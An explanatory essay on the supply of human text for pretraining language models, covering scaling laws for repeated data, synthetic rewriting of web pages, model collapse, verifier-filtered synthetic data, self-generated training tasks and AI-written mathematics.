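Present methods need so much text that developers could run out of it. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told a machine learning conference in Vancouver that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to a report from The Verge reposted in Low (2024), *OpenAI Cofounder Says 'Peak Data' Reached*. He argued that computing power keeps growing through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet" (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He called data the fossil fuel of AI. In an earlier conversation with Patel, he had said that the data situation was "still quite good", according to Understanding AI.

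### Pretraining since 2024

OpenAI's models from o1 to the GPT-5 series seemed for a while to fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence of a shortage of text. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built them all on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its improvements came from later stages of training, especially RL. SemiAnalysis attributes this to problems with OpenAI's pretraining, which the company has since fixed. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, said that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any Google had seen and that there was no sign of a limit.

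Training runs have also kept growing. GPT-6 Astra took nearly $10^{27}$ calculations, about 3,000 times as many as GPT-3, according to New York Times figures cited in Michael Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026). If all of those calculations had gone into pretraining, the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight would call for a little under 60 trillion tokens. Epoch's central estimate implies about 100 trillion different usable tokens, so even a run this large need not exhaust the supply. Chips limit growth too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an estimate that releasing a model a hundred times larger every three years would require computing power to grow fivefold every year.

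Sutskever was right that the supply of text would not keep up with computing power. Pretraining continues, but it has changed. Nearly half of the corpus behind some of the K2-Horizon models is synthetic.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to stretch a collection of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how much this helps. A network with 8.7 billion weights that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the amount of new text, $D'$, that would have the same effect as the repeated text:

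$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ is a constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times the original text.

In this formula repetition never does harm, but in practice it can. After enough passes a network begins to memorise particular passages, and its predictions on other text get worse, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the usual scaling law:

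$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that no network could remove, and the next two terms are the loss added by having too small a network and too little training. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of weights $N$, and shrinks as the amount of text grows. In a fuller version of the formula, each repeat adds more to the penalty than the one before.

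The penalty changes the advice to a developer with computing power to spare. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using most of it for more passes over the same text, whereas Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell recommend a larger network and fewer passes. The Cornell team tested both recommendations, along with the standard scaling law, which treats repeated text as new. They trained each network on 500 million unique tokens, with a computing budget of $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

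| Recommendation | Weights | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Developers can also make it harder for a network to memorise. One method is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps improving predictions. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

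Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much a language model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Their largest networks did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. They also trained several networks on the same text, each with different starting weights and document order, and averaged the networks' predictions. Three networks of 300 million weights each, averaged this way, did better than their estimate for a single network of unlimited size, perhaps because each one learned different patterns. They estimate that this approach, with many large networks, would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. Running many networks takes a lot of computing power, but a single small network trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

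Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that hiding random input tokens during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Another response to the shortage of text is to train the model on artificial patterns first.

These gains would last less time than their size suggests. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year while web text grows by 3%. The best dataset size rises with the square root of computation, so fourfold growth in computation requires twice as much text. At that rate, a factor of 5.17 lasts about 2.4 years. The factor comes from experiments with 200 million tokens, 165,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4 trained on, although the researchers predict from their scaling laws that the gain will persist with more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers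 could also keep the text fixed and make networks larger. This could match the benefit of up to a hundredfold increase in computation, or a little over three years of growth, before progress levelled off.

### Rewriting web pages

A language model can rewrite a page so that the next network trains on the same information in different words. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models turn web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained new networks on the results and averaged each network's scores on 12 tests. A network trained on the best collection of ordinary web text they tried averaged 13.8.

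| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Some of the improvement may come from the format, since a page rewritten as questions resembles a test. Networks trained on rewritten text did worse on tests of common sense than those trained on web text, and mixing in real pages helped mostly by raising scores on language understanding. People's writing is more varied than a model's, and variety seems to matter a lot here. One of the rewriting models, Qwen 3, followed the instructions perfectly but began 115 of 1,000 documents with the same words. Another, SmolLM2, finished only 68% of its solutions, yet networks learned more from its documents than from Qwen 3's.

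Rewriting web pages for training doesn't require a powerful model. Networks learned about as much from pages rewritten by a model with a billion weights as from pages rewritten by one with 27 billion. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found that adding rewritten pages to the best tenth of a web collection usually helped more than doubling the collection did.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) later rewrote each page 32 times. With 200 million tokens of real text, this was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80.

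The rewriting model in that study, Llama 3.1, had learned from about 75,000 times as much text as the experiment used, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge that wasn't in the original pages. The researchers give reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation, but a developer who had already trained on all the available text would have no better-informed model to do the rewriting.

### Where new information comes from

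Suppose a developer wants more training text about probability. A model writes a problem about drawing coloured balls from a bag, then writes 16 solutions. A separate program simulates the draw a million times and compares the result with each answer. The developer's software discards the solutions whose answers don't match, removes near-duplicates and adds the rest to the training set. The next model learns to predict them like any other text.

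The simulation adds information the model didn't have. If the model solves such problems a quarter of the time, about 12 of its 16 solutions are wrong, and it may not be able to identify the correct ones. Learning that a particular solution is correct provides 2 bits of information.

Outside mathematics and code, the information can come from a tool, such as a search of current rent laws, or from an experiment, such as bending a new alloy until it cracks. It can also come from people. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a Chinese report on the market for training data, describes a project by the data company Snorkel AI and a New York cancer centre. Specialists wrote eight rules for sorting patient records and improved them by testing on 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified patients' HER2 type, which helps doctors choose a cancer treatment, with 93% accuracy.

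A model can sometimes improve without outside information, because working out the consequences of what it knows takes computation. For example, multiplying two six-digit numbers requires no new facts, but a network may not be able to do it in one step until it has trained on worked examples. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a new network trained to imitate an old one of the same size reached a lower loss than the old one.

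### Model collapse

Repeatedly training on unfiltered output tends to make models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million pages. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

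$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 37\%.$$

A model trained only on those pages can't learn about the disease. If each new model trains only on a million pages written by the previous one, the chance that the disease has disappeared from the text after ten rounds is about 84%. Real networks also learn the frequencies imperfectly, and later networks inherit these errors.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Perplexity on the real articles rose from 20 to 28. In one example, the ninth model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the harm was minor.

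Developers can avoid the worst of this because the old human text still exists. Several studies have found that errors stay limited if synthetic text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it, although others found harm from even a small synthetic share. Niklaus and colleagues found that rewritten pages helped at every share they tried, from 10% to 90%. But they tested only one round of rewriting, and each rewritten page was based on a real one.

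Filtering a model's output can also prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. Without a filter, the digits degenerated. When a checker rejected poor pictures, the digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

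The quality of the checker limits this improvement. The researchers studied a simple case in which a model estimates a list of numbers, $\theta$, that relates $x$ to $y$. The checker has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example if

$$\left|y - x^\top \theta_c\right| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

where $r$ and $\sigma_c$ set how far $y$ may be from the value the checker expects. The filter removes some random errors at first, so the model improves. Over many rounds, however, the model's estimate approaches $\theta_c$ even if $\theta_c$ is wrong. This is a serious problem for a language model that grades legal advice, because the next model can inherit its misunderstandings. A program that checks formal proofs has no such bias about which proofs are valid.

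### Models that set their own tasks

A model can also write the questions when a program can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues used one model to invent and solve short programming puzzles. In some puzzles, the model was given a program and an input and had to work out the output. In others, it had to find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fit several examples. A computer ran the programs to check the answers.

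The model invented puzzles and then tried to solve them. If it solved a puzzle in a share $s$ of its attempts, it earned a reward of $1-s$ for inventing it, but it earned nothing if it solved the puzzle every time or never. This encouraged it to invent puzzles that were difficult but possible. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, although no person had written any of the training tasks.

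The "zero" in the title refers only to those tasks. The model came from the Qwen2.5 family, which was pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, so it could already program before it began inventing puzzles. The same method raised a Llama model's score by only about 3 points, which suggests that the gain depends heavily on the base model.

*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, also started from pretrained models, including Qwen3. It had no program to check answers, so it treated the model's most common answer to each question as correct. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of those answers that were actually correct fell from about 79% to 63%. These systems can do without exercises written by people, but neither shows that a model can do without human text. AlphaZero started from random weights, but it learned only board games.

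### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Most results took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

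The model proved things that nobody had proved before, so a model built on human text isn't limited to what people have written. Models routinely write sentences that nobody has written before. Similarly, a model can learn from text which proof steps are reasonable and then find a sequence that no one has tried.

A theorem can be new even if its proof only combines known methods, and mathematicians prove many theorems this way. The model may have done the same in many of its proofs, but outside researchers can't examine a closed model to find out.

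The manuscripts don't show whether AI could have learned to prove these results without human text. Formal mathematics suits AlphaZero's approach in some ways, because its rules are exact and a program can check each proof. But random steps almost never prove anything interesting, and there is no opponent of equal strength to make success likely. There are also endless uninteresting true statements, such as 48,211 + 5 = 48,216. People had defined the objects in OpenAI's problems and decided which questions about them were worth asking. A system without human text might eventually develop its own sense of what is interesting, as people did, but it might then study quite different mathematics.

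### How much human text do models still need?

Human text may now be needed mainly to get a model started. Once a model can make sensible attempts at a task, programs can check those attempts and RL can improve the model without new human writing. *Absolute Zero* fits this view, and so does mathematics that goes beyond the published literature. Better use of limited text may also reduce the amount needed at the start. But the Qwen models in *Absolute Zero* had trained on trillions of tokens before they generated their own tasks, so their results don't show how little text would have been enough. A better test would be to pretrain several models on different amounts of text, give them all the same RL, and compare their final performance.

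In fields without reliable checks, models probably still get most of their abilities from text. No program can check a letter of condolence, and a court may take years to decide whether a contract clause is valid. Human raters can judge such work, but they are slow and expensive, and a model that replaces them may pass its own mistakes on to the model being trained. This fits Byrnes's view that imitation still supplies most of a model's abilities.

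Companies are still paying for human knowledge. 姚 reports that Snorkel AI's valuation tripled in a year to over $3.5 billion while its revenue grew 18-fold. Companies like Snorkel sell carefully designed data for professional tasks, so their growth shows demand for expertise more than for large amounts of ordinary text. The broad supply of text may matter too. Patel and Han found that better data accounted for most of the recent progress in pretraining, and they warn that this progress will stall if synthetic data can't extend the supply. They have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fall short, but they didn't test whether it would.

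The need for human text also depends on how quickly someone can check an answer. A laboratory can measure within days whether a proposed drug binds to a protein, but trials may take years to show whether it helps patients. Until then, a model that advises doctors has to rely largely on what people already know.
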